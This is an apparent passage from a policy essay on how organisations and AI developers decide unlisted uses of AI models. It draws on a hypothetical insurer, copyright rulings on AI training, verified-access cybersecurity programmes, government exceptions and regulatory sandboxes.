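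Such reports help only if somebody reads them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a September 2025 test in which the group's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They reported harmful answers to OpenAI and almost always heard nothing back. This was a small test of one channel, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. But people who get no answer tend to stop reporting, much as clerks who expect a refusal stop applying.

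Outsiders who review refusals need to see the material in dispute to tell whether a rule is bad or a good rule was applied badly. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears complaints about social media platforms, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the body complains that platforms could not or would not supply the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

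### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the insurer switches to a restriction list and installs a monitor that flags suspicious requests. In a year, staff make 100,000 requests that no entry covers, and 100 of them (0.1%) are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. These figures are invented.

The monitor flags 90 harmful requests and 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 1,998. Only about 4% of the 2,088 flags are for harmful requests, although the monitor classifies about 98% of all requests correctly. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones.

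If the insurer uses the share of flagged requests as its estimate of leakage, it gets 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate. That could lead it to choose the wrong default. Suppose a harmful use does irreversible damage, as in the earlier example, and each request counts as a separate use. At 2.1%, the expected loss is about 213 from allowing unlisted uses and about 51 from forbidding them, so the insurer would forbid them. At the true rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is about 10 from allowing them and about 52 from forbidding them, so the inflated estimate would have caused a year of ossification.

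The trend in flags is just as unreliable. If an engineer adjusts the monitor so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests instead of 2%, the number of flags falls from 2,088 to 1,089 even though staff behave as before.

A better method is to have reviewers read a random sample of the flags. If they find that 4.3% are harmful, the insurer can infer that about 90 of all the flags are real cases, and dividing by the monitor's 90% detection rate gives the correct total of 100. But that detection rate comes from known kinds of harm. If the monitor catches only 30 of 100 cases of a harm that nobody foresaw, dividing by 90% gives an estimate of just 33. The 70 missed cases are among the roughly 98,000 requests that the monitor did not flag, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about an even chance of finding none.

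### Indicators for both errors

A keeper can still watch a few numbers, provided somebody records the reason for each decision.

The share of refusals reversed on appeal is the most widely published sign of overblocking. Maynard analysed official filings under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that very large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed or partly reversed 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's 10.6% is much lower, but complaints to a large platform cover many kinds of decision besides bans, so the gap is weak evidence of whose rules are better. The reason for each reversal is more useful to the keeper of a list than the total. If the insurer's officer reverses a refusal because the entry made no sense for the case, she has found an error in the list, whereas a colleague's misreading of an entry calls for training.

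Approvals made by exception are more direct evidence that the list has failed to keep up. When three in ten of the uses that the insurer approves need an exception, the list no longer describes what the firm considers acceptable. The share of approvals that need an exception can also fall for a bad reason, such as a slow procedure that discourages people from applying, so the officer should also check the number of applications.

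To measure leakage, the list's keeper should count harmful cases that broke no written rule. The count should include cases like the toxin research, where the company had to rely on an unrelated rule, but not cases like the Yemeni rockets, where the right rule existed and enforcement failed. OpenAI's experience in 2022 suggests that the time staff take to act on a known case is another sign of leakage. If they hesitate over conduct they all agree is harmful, they probably have no written rule to cite.

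An unused entry on a permission list may describe an obsolete task, or its conditions may be so strict that nobody can meet them. A few conversations with staff would usually show which. A prohibition that nobody breaks may be pointless, or it may be deterring people. A ban on designing biological weapons should stay on the list even if nobody ever breaks it.

These numbers leave out clerks who wanted to use the model for something unlisted but never asked. To count them, the insurer has to look for them, for instance by asking staff which uses they considered and dropped. It could also suspend a rule for a small group and observe the results, as OpenAI did in its pilot of longer texts. For example, the insurer could let one randomly chosen claims office use the model for any task that didn't involve medical files. It would then see from a month of that office's logs which uses the list had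 been suppressing in the other offices.

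## Deciding whether an old entry covers a new use

Suppose the logs from that claims office show clerks using the model to copy policy numbers from scanned letters into a spreadsheet. The compliance officer could immediately allow this in every office by ruling that "summarising" covers the task. Courts have decided questions like this for centuries, using rules of thumb that lawyers call canons of interpretation.

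### Canons for stretching an entry, or refusing to

Under one canon of interpretation, naming some things excludes others. An English statute of 1601 let parishes tax the occupiers of land, houses and coal mines, among other property, to support the poor. In *R v Inhabitants of Sedgley* (1831), the court held that limestone mines were exempt because Parliament had named coal mines and no others. This reasoning assumes that the drafters considered the alternatives and left them out on purpose. Parliament knew in 1601 that other mines existed. The canon has little force in the insurer's case because the insurer had never imagined the clerks' request.

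Courts also read general words in light of the specific words beside them. A US statute of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen car, truck, motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails" across state lines. In *McBoyle v United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, because the listed examples all suggested vehicles that run on land. Justice Holmes added that people deserve fair warning of what the criminal law forbids. The case for a narrow reading is therefore strongest where someone will be punished for misreading the law.

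Courts also apply old statutes to later technology. The Telegraph Act 1869 gave the British Post Office a monopoly on telegraphs, which Parliament defined as apparatus for sending messages by electric signals. In *Attorney General v Edison Telephone Company* (1880), the court held that a telephone was a telegraph, although telephones did not exist in 1869. The drafters had made this easy by describing what the apparatus did instead of how it was built.

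The compliance officer could use these canons to reach either result. She could refuse the clerks because the firm named two tasks and theirs is not one of them, or she could allow the task because picking out the important part of a letter is summarising, whatever tool does it. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn made this complaint about canons in 1950, listing 28 pairs of opposing canons, all used by courts. Canons are more useful for finding the available arguments than for predicting which one will win.

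### Five versions of the same permission

AI training is an example of a new use that several legal systems had to fit into different texts. Training a model on protected works usually involves copying them into a dataset and processing them. As Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, this is generally illegal without a licence unless an exception applies. In a country with a closed set of exceptions, that set is a list of permitted uses.

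The EU's 2001 copyright directive lists 21 exceptions, 20 of them optional for member states, and a recital describes the list as exhaustive. None of the exceptions mentions data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data. The nearest entry covers temporary copies that form part of a technical process. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring firm relied on that entry to scan newspaper articles, search them for keywords and print each keyword with five words on either side. The EU Court of Justice held that exceptions must be read strictly and that the printouts were not temporary. In *Pelham* (2019), it held that member states could not add their own exceptions, which ruled out Germany's general provision for "free use".

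Since interpretation had failed, the EU had to amend its law. The European Commission proposed a text and data mining exception for research in September 2016, and the directive of April 2019 contained two exceptions. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put both into national law.

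Britain adopted an exception for text mining earlier, in June 2014, after the government-commissioned Hargreaves Review recommended one in May 2011. The exception covers computational analysis only for non-commercial research. No reasonable reading of "non-commercial" would cover a company training a model for sale. In 2022 the government proposed extending the exception to any purpose, but it withdrew the plan after creative industries objected.

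Japan combined a list with a general clause. It had permitted copying for computer analysis since 2010, and in January 2019 it replaced that provision with Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act. The article names three uses, including data analysis, and permits any other use whose purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings a work expresses. It excludes copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The general clause covers most AI training without anyone having to argue about the word "mining". Applying the article still requires judgment. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs took the view that the article does not protect a developer who trains a model partly to reproduce the creative expression in the training works.

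The United States has an open standard, fair use, under which a court weighs the circumstances of each case.

| Provision | In force | What it permits | Commercial AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2001 exceptions | National law due December 2002 | 21 listed uses | Only through the narrow entry for temporary copies |
| EU, 2019, Article 3 | National law due June 2021 | Mining by research and heritage institutions for scientific research | No |
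| EU, 2019, Article 4 | National law due June 2021 | Mining by anyone with lawful access, unless the owner opts out | Disputed |
| UK, section 29A | June 2014 | Analysis for non-commercial research | No |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | January 2019 | Listed uses, and others not aimed at enjoying the work | Usually |
| US, section 107 | January 1978 | Any use that is fair on four factors | Case by case |

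A decade passed between the Hargreaves recommendation and the EU's deadline for national law. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eighteen months after that deadline. European courts soon had to decide whether the new entries covered a use that had barely existed when legislators drafted them.

### Is training a kind of mining?

The wording of the 2019 directive favours developers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, quotes its definition of mining, which covers any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information. That information "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations", so naming patterns does not exclude other kinds of information. Training extracts statistical patterns from text. The counterargument is that training has a different purpose from mining, because the developer wants a model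 that can write rather than information about the novels it is trained on.

The court in the first German case avoided this question. LAION, a non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description, which developers can use to train image generators. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION downloaded a preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021 and used software to check whether the picture matched its description. LAION kept the link and the description but not the picture, and Kneschke sued.

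He lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court held that checking a picture against its description is itself an analysis that generates information, so it did not matter whether training a model would also count as mining. Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training* points out that the court deliberately left that question open. This is a cautious way to extend an entry, because the ruling covers little beyond the use before the court. It also gave model developers less guidance than they wanted.

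LAION also won under the research exception, although commercial developers can use the dataset. The court accepted commercial use as a natural result of publishing research openly. It could do so because, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* notes, EU legislation provides little formal definition of scientific research.

Whether the agency had validly opted out was harder to decide. Its website barred "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" in ordinary English, but under German law a reservation for online works counts only if it is machine-readable. The regional court suggested that plain language could qualify if existing technology could detect it. The appeal court required that machines be able to interpret the reservation, and found that Kneschke had not shown that they could in 2021. A language model can easily interpret the notice today, so it might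 now be a valid opt-out even though neither the notice nor the law has changed.

At Germany's Federal Court of Justice in September 2026, the two sides disagreed about what "mining" means in the entry. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges looked ready to refer the dispute to the EU Court of Justice. The federal court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would further delay the answer to Kneschke's claim, which concerns a download from 2021.

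A Munich court was less accommodating to developers in November 2025, when it ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German collecting society, that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and it had returned altered but recognisable versions without searching the web. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats lyrics memorised in a model's parameters as copies. It accepts that the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but excludes copies made by training the model, because these do more than prepare for mining.

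The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy. It reasoned that even if the legislature had not known that models could memorise works, the interests involved were different. Ordinary mining extracts information without affecting the author's market, while a model that can reproduce a song may replace a licensed copy. The court asked whether the reason for the old permission still applied, which is a better question than whether the new use fits the dictionary definition of mining. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

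A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London took a different view of what a model contains. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it accepted that the word "article" in the UK's 1988 copyright statute could cover something intangible, such as a file, which allowed the old word to apply to newer technology. But it ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The two rulings concern different models and statutes, but together they show how much a legal result can depend on a judge's account of the technology.

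### The first case at the EU Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice may give a binding answer for the whole EU in *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to it in April 2025. Like Company runs news websites and says that Google's chatbot, Gemini, infringed its rights as a press publisher. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini invented a pool measuring 25 metres by 15.

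Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he answered them anyway and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar set two limits on this permission. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Even a reservation in a website's terms of use could count as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

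Szpunar also had to decide whether an existing restriction covered a new use. The 2019 directive gives press publishers rights over the "online use" of their articles. He concluded that this includes retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question. Google could still be within the law, because anyone may repeat facts. A chatbot's provider risks infringement if the chatbot gets past a paywall or other barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably doesn't follow the article that closely, since much of it was not in the article.

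Szpunar's view of training is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's and would help developers more. But he called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) states that his opinion does not bind the judges. If they agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they may decide the case without saying whether training is mining. A reference from the LAION case would then be their next opportunity to decide that question.

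Some scholars think training a model requires no exception. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and does not in itself reproduce protected expression. Bonadio also argues that if training did require an exception, Article 4 would permit it. The first argument is weakest for models that can output their training data verbatim, as the Munich case showed.

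### How American courts apply an open standard

American copyright law permits any fair use, rather than only the uses on a closed list. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Google could therefore start scanning library books for a search service in 2004 without waiting for Congress to create an exception. Authors sued in 2005, and Google did not learn whether the scanning was lawful until an appeal court ruled in its favor in 2015, eleven years after it started.

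In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on AI training within two days of each other. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use for Anthropic to train Claude on books and to buy and scan printed books, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

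The two judges disagreed about market harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model can produce vastly more competing works than a schoolchild can. If his view prevails, the same training could be fair or unfair depending on the evidence each group of authors collects. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware had already rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, where a company had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool.

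Anthropic agreed to settle the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement concerned the pirated copies, not the training, which Alsup had already ruled was fair use. Fair use therefore protected the new use but not every step Anthropic had taken to make it possible, and the company learned which steps were unprotected only after it had taken them.

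### Is interpretation really faster?

For the insurer, interpretation is quicker than amendment, because the compliance officer can rule in an afternoon and nobody will appeal. But an authoritative interpretation can take about as long as an amendment. In the EU, amending the law took about four years and nine months, from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for member states to update their national laws. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the EU's highest court has still not ruled on whether training an AI model counts as text and data mining.

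A developer who believes that an old entry covers model training can start today and risk being wrong, whereas one who needs an amendment has to wait for it. Relying on an old entry favours companies that can afford a large settlement. It also disadvantages rights holders, because a ruling in their favour may come years after the models are in use.

Interpretation may also allow a use that the drafters would have refused. Axel Voss, who steered the 2019 directive through the European Parliament, has since said that its drafters did not have generative AI in mind. They might still have allowed it, since a recital to the directive mentions mining for the "development of new applications or technologies". Today's politicians disagree. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen insists that the exception covers AI training, while the Parliament is exploring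 whether to make developers pay for licences.

A court choosing between those positions can only permit or forbid the use, while legislators can also set up a payment scheme. IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* (2026) summarises a proposal for fair remuneration and a public register of opt-outs, run by the EU's intellectual property office. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) prefers to keep the opt-out, with standard machine-readable signals, and notes that copyright still applies to what a trained model produces. Biga also concedes that every arrangement trades gains for AI developers against gains for rights holders. That trade-off is a reason to send the question back to whoever has authority to write the list.

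### A test for stretching an entry

Four questions can help a keeper decide whether to stretch an entry:

1. Would an ordinary reader of the entry accept that its words cover the new use?
2. Does the reason for permitting the old use apply to the new one, with no new kind of harm and no new group of people bearing it?
3. Do the entry's conditions, such as an opt-out or a human check, still work for the new use?
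4. Can the keeper allow this use without also allowing others that ought to be refused?

If all four answers are yes, stretching the entry to cover the new use is defensible, and the keeper should publish the ruling. If any answer is no, the list needs an amendment. It also needs one if the new use is acceptable only under a condition the entry lacks, such as payment or a cap. Where a mistake could do lasting damage, even a doubtful answer should count as a no.

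LAION's check of pictures against their descriptions does well on this test. It is weakest on the third question, because the agency had tried to opt out in words that the software of the time could not interpret. Memorised song lyrics fail the second question, as the Munich court found. Training in general is harder to classify because it fits the words of Article 4, but its products can compete with the authors whose works were used, which the products of ordinary mining rarely do. Courts can reasonably treat training as permitted under the present text, but the EU's legislators should still decide whether authors are owed payment.

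The clerks' request contains two uses. Having the model read a letter and return the policy number is close to summarising, because the output is a short text drawn from a long one and the clerk can check it at a glance. The officer can allow that under the existing entry, provided she limits her ruling to details the clerk could have copied by hand. She needs a new entry to let the model move the cursor and type into the spreadsheet, because it could then change the firm's records, a risk the insurer never considered when it allowed "summarising".

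## Allowing an unlisted use before the list changes

The insurer's committee may need months to write an entry that lets the model type into the claims spreadsheet. In the meantime, the compliance officer can give one claims office an individual exception. Every other office stays under the old text, so a mistake would damage only one office's records. The exception will also give the committee some experience to consider when it votes.

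### The terms of an exception

The officer should take the application from the office manager, who can be held responsible for the result, rather than from a clerk. The manager has to say which records the model can access and what would happen if it entered a wrong number. The officer then requires that the model work in a copy of the spreadsheet and that a clerk check one row in ten before anyone merges the copy into the original. The officer also sets the exception to expire after twelve weeks, so someone has to reapply to keep it.

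Two more terms help people outside that office. The officer posts a notice describing the use and its conditions, so that other managers know they can request the same use, and she sends the committee a record of the errors the clerks found. A busy officer will be tempted to skip both, because the applicant doesn't need either.

### Exceptions for security testers and biologists

AI companies run procedures like this on a much larger scale, mostly for cybersecurity. A security tester and a criminal may both ask a model for a program that exploits a flaw in a company's network. Nothing in the request proves that the tester has the company's permission, so a list entry about the request cannot distinguish the two, but checking who is asking sometimes can.

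Anthropic's Usage Policy already permits testing that the system's owner has authorised, but Anthropic's automatic safeguards still block some of this work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that loosens the safeguards for approved users, who must still follow the policy in full. The scheme changes how Anthropic enforces its list for these users, not the list itself, though the practical effect for a blocked tester is almost the same.

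Anthropic's programme has three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has had two since 7 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks |
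| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of power grids, bank transfer systems and the like | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Not stated |

An individual who wants Defense Access shows Anthropic a government photo ID and describes the work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one proof of its standing, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year.

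The conditions are strict. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to watch for misuse. An organisation that exceeds its cap on users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, so a testing firm, which mostly works on other people's, needs a further approval for each service it sells. Approvals have no stated end date, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw them.

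In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave a single target of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. By December, the target for Defense Access had fallen to two days, while high demand was delaying Red Team reviews beyond their two-week target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and anyone refused can reapply after seven days. Even a late decision is fast compared with the 328 days Anthropic's policy took to address computer use.

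Anthropic's safeguards send questions about life-science research to its Opus models instead of its most capable ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved professionals the stronger Mythos 5.1 model, with safeguards designed for research. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to open the programme to more scientists later. OpenAI has a similar scheme, and checks an applicant's identity and affiliation and whether the research fits the institution's mission.

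Daybreak's conditions for individuals mostly concern account security. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and it gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply or lose access. Even after approval, Daybreak applies only when someone switches it on for a request, which is a sensible way to confine an exception to the work that needs it.

Daybreak approvals also become less useful with each model release, even though the user's work and identity haven't changed. According to OpenAI, an individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but the standard refusals on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. A scheme meant to spare people the wait for an amendment therefore has a delay of its own, though there is a safety reason for it, since a stronger model can do more damage if misused.

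### Exceptions for governments

The schemes for testers and biologists mostly loosen filters. OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions to the text of their policies, chiefly for governments.

Under a clause headed "OpenAI-approved use", in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI may exempt specific partners from some of its restrictions. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. Under the same policy, OpenAI prohibits national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless it has reviewed and approved them, so a police force that wants the model to summarise witness statements needs approval first. The October 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence work, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, and the new version added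 law enforcement.

OpenAI made partnerships before it put these terms into its usage policy. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published on 8 July 2026, the company said that in the previous month it had agreed cybersecurity access with eight countries, including Japan and Germany, and with EU institutions. It published its principles for such work the same day, 135 days before the revised usage policy incorporated them. The principles rule out some uses for every partner, such as mass domestic surveillance and decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment.

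Anthropic makes exceptions to its usage policy by contract. The one example in *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as of December 2025, was that Anthropic might let carefully selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Anthropic decided which agencies qualified by considering whether its models suited the task, the agency's legal powers, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the extent of independent and democratic oversight.

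The exception applied only to models at level 2 on Anthropic's risk scale, so it excluded the stronger models Anthropic had placed at level 3. The criteria are reasonable, but most of them describe the agency rather than the task, so they are little help when a trusted agency thinks of a use that neither side discussed. Anthropic and the Pentagon later had a dispute over roughly this problem.

### What sandboxes and no-action letters achieved

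The AI schemes are too new to have published much about their results. Financial regulators have made exceptions of this kind for longer.

In 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox, where firms can apply to test new products on a limited number of real customers, usually for about six months. The regulator can give a firm a restricted licence, advise it on how the rules apply, or waive some of the regulator's own rules, but it cannot waive an act of Parliament. The regulator accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first two rounds, and 41 firms went on to test. About 90% of the firms in the first round continued towards a wider launch.

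That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the regulator had picked firms with promising products. Cornelli and colleagues (2020), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, tried to correct for this by using the fact that firms entered in successive rounds. They found that entering the sandbox raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15%. Investors evidently valued the reduced uncertainty. Funding data cannot show whether customers were better off or whether the regulator improved its rules as a result.

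In the United States, a regulator can issue a no-action letter, in which its staff state that they do not intend to recommend enforcement against a described activity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave its first to Upstart, an online lender, in September 2017. Upstart used information such as education and employment history to decide who could borrow, and it was unclear how fair-lending law applied to this. In return for the letter, the company had to report on its lending. By 2019, Upstart's own figures showed that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would, at average interest rates 16% lower. The bureau might not have had these figures without the letter.

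In 2020 the bureau issued a second letter, valid for three years. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the bureau would have had to review them first. The company asked to give up the letter instead, and the bureau agreed. An exception that describes a use precisely is a small closed list, and after about eighteen months this one no longer covered the changes Upstart wanted to make.

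### When exceptions become a second list

After a few years of exceptions, the published list may no longer match what its keeper allows. An outsider reads that a use is forbidden, while some users have permission for it on terms nobody else can see.

OpenAI's Daybreak Red is for organisations, but OpenAI says some individuals may have access "as an exception". Individuals cannot apply, so others in the same position have no way to ask for the same treatment. For government work, OpenAI expects its decisions to form a body of "case law" that makes its principles clearer over time. It plans to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, and to announce changes to the principles, so outsiders will learn when a principle changes but may never see the decisions that led to the change.

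Those who hold the exceptions supply some of the missing information. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, a security company announced its acceptance and published what it called the first public map of how the industry uses the programme. Members have a commercial reason to publicise their approval but little reason to describe its limits.

The insurer's officer could publish a register of exceptions that leaves out names, since a list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model would be useful to thieves. Each exception would get one line giving the use, the conditions, the reason and the end date. If the officer is embarrassed to write a line, she probably shouldn't have granted the exception. Any exception without a line in the register after a month should lapse.

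### Who gets exceptions first

Large, well-known organisations tend to get exceptions before anyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a small group under Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the group secured the world's most critical software and had time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Independent researchers could not apply for a model of that class until October. Glasswing members then moved into the Specialized tier without needing a new approval for current models.

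The order is defensible on safety grounds because a flaw in widely used software affects everyone who runs it. Other preferences are harder to justify that way. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, even though OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A service agreement makes a user easier to identify and hold to conditions, but a university could do the same by confirming that a researcher works there.

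Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI has also committed money, and according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers are among those who can register for support. Credits help with the bill, but a two-person firm may have more trouble providing the required evidence. Anthropic's alternative route for small testing firms addresses that problem more directly, even if it involves more paperwork than the route for established firms.

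Anthropic has also found a way to spare some users from applying. Security products can run Mythos in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. A small hospital that buys such a product benefits from the model but can't ask it for an exploit. The insurer could do much the same by giving every office a tool that can only copy policy numbers into the spreadsheet.

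### Turning repeated exceptions into an entry

Exceptions also persist because each one satisfies the people who complained loudest, which leaves the keeper with one less reason to change the list.

American regulators relied on individual exemptions for decades to allow exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange throughout the day. The 1940 law governing funds did not fit this design, so from 1992 each new sponsor needed an exemption from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission proposed a general rule in 2008 but did not adopt one until September 2019, after more than 300 exemptions. By then the conditions of those exemptions had come to differ, and sponsors with early ones had more freedom than later competitors in choosing the securities they exchanged for fund shares. OpenAI's older customers similarly kept longer text limits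 than newcomers.

Anthropic has moved faster in one case. Fable 5, its first widely available model of the Mythos class, came with safeguards that blocked security work with both harmful and helpful applications. With the next version, Anthropic let everyone use the model to find software vulnerabilities but still diverted requests to write exploits to its Opus models. Together with more precise filters, this change was expected to cut interruptions from the cyber safeguards by about 60% per session for users of its coding tool. Anthropic allowed the safer of the two uses at its own discretion, and no rule requires it to reconsider the other.

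The insurer could commit to a rule that once thirteen offices have each used the same exception for eight weeks without an incident, the officer must propose adding it to the list within 30 days.

The number thirteen comes from the earlier cost comparison. In the insurer's first example, forbidding a use was cheaper only if the chance of harm exceeded about 21%. If the spreadsheet task were that risky, it would go wrong in about one office in five, and the chance of thirteen offices in a row having no incident would be 0.79 to the power of 13, or about 5%. A clean run of thirteen is therefore fairly strong evidence that the risk is low enough to allow the task everywhere. A single minor incident needn't end the count, since 22 offices with at most one incident in total would be about as convincing.

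If the officer grants three exceptions a month, the thirteenth comes in the fifth month and its eight weeks end in the seventh. The committee would have a proposal by the eighth month, and thirteen offices would have benefited while the committee waited.

Counting harmless exceptions does not work for uses that could do lasting damage. In the example where a harmful use might publish every customer's medical records, allowing the use was the better choice only if the chance of harm was below about one in 200. Showing this by counting would take about 590 harmless exceptions, which is more than the insurer has offices. Someone has to judge such a use on its merits, however good its record looks.

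The rule also depends on what counts as the same exception. An officer who doesn't want an amendment could describe each case slightly differently and never reach thirteen. A public register makes that harder, because any manager can count the entries. The rule also needs a definition of an incident, fixed in advance, and someone to look for incidents, because otherwise there may be none on record only because nobody checked.

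The thirteen offices worked under conditions, and they are probably more careful than the rest because their managers took the trouble to apply. The new entry should therefore keep those conditions at first, including the copied spreadsheet and the check of one row in ten. The committee can still reject the proposal, but it should then give its reasons. It should also end the exceptions, unless it can explain why the thirteen offices may continue a use that is too risky for the others.

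## Who decides on uses a contract did not foresee: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The insurer's committee can overrule its compliance officer because both work for the same firm. When a list of uses is in a contract between two organisations, neither can overrule the other, so they can end up fighting over who had the right to decide on a new use. Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) have been fighting over this in two courts since March 2026.

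### The right to decide what a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what happens in every situation, which is true of nearly all contracts. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that what matters in such a contract is who holds the residual rights of control, the right to decide everything the contract does not mention. In one of their examples, an insurer and its sales agent cannot write down everything either might do with a list of clients, so whoever owns the list decides on the uses their contract leaves out. They expected agents to own the list where renewals depend heavily on the agent's effort, and insurers to own it elsewhere.

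Suppose the insurer's contract with its AI developer mentions only summarising and translating, and the clerks want the model to fill in spreadsheets. The new use is worth 100 to the insurer and costs the developer 20 in support and risk to its reputation (invented figures). If the insurer holds the residual rights, it can start without the developer's permission. If the developer holds them, it can refuse until the insurer pays. If they split the gain of 80 equally, the insurer pays the developer 60 and each gains 40.

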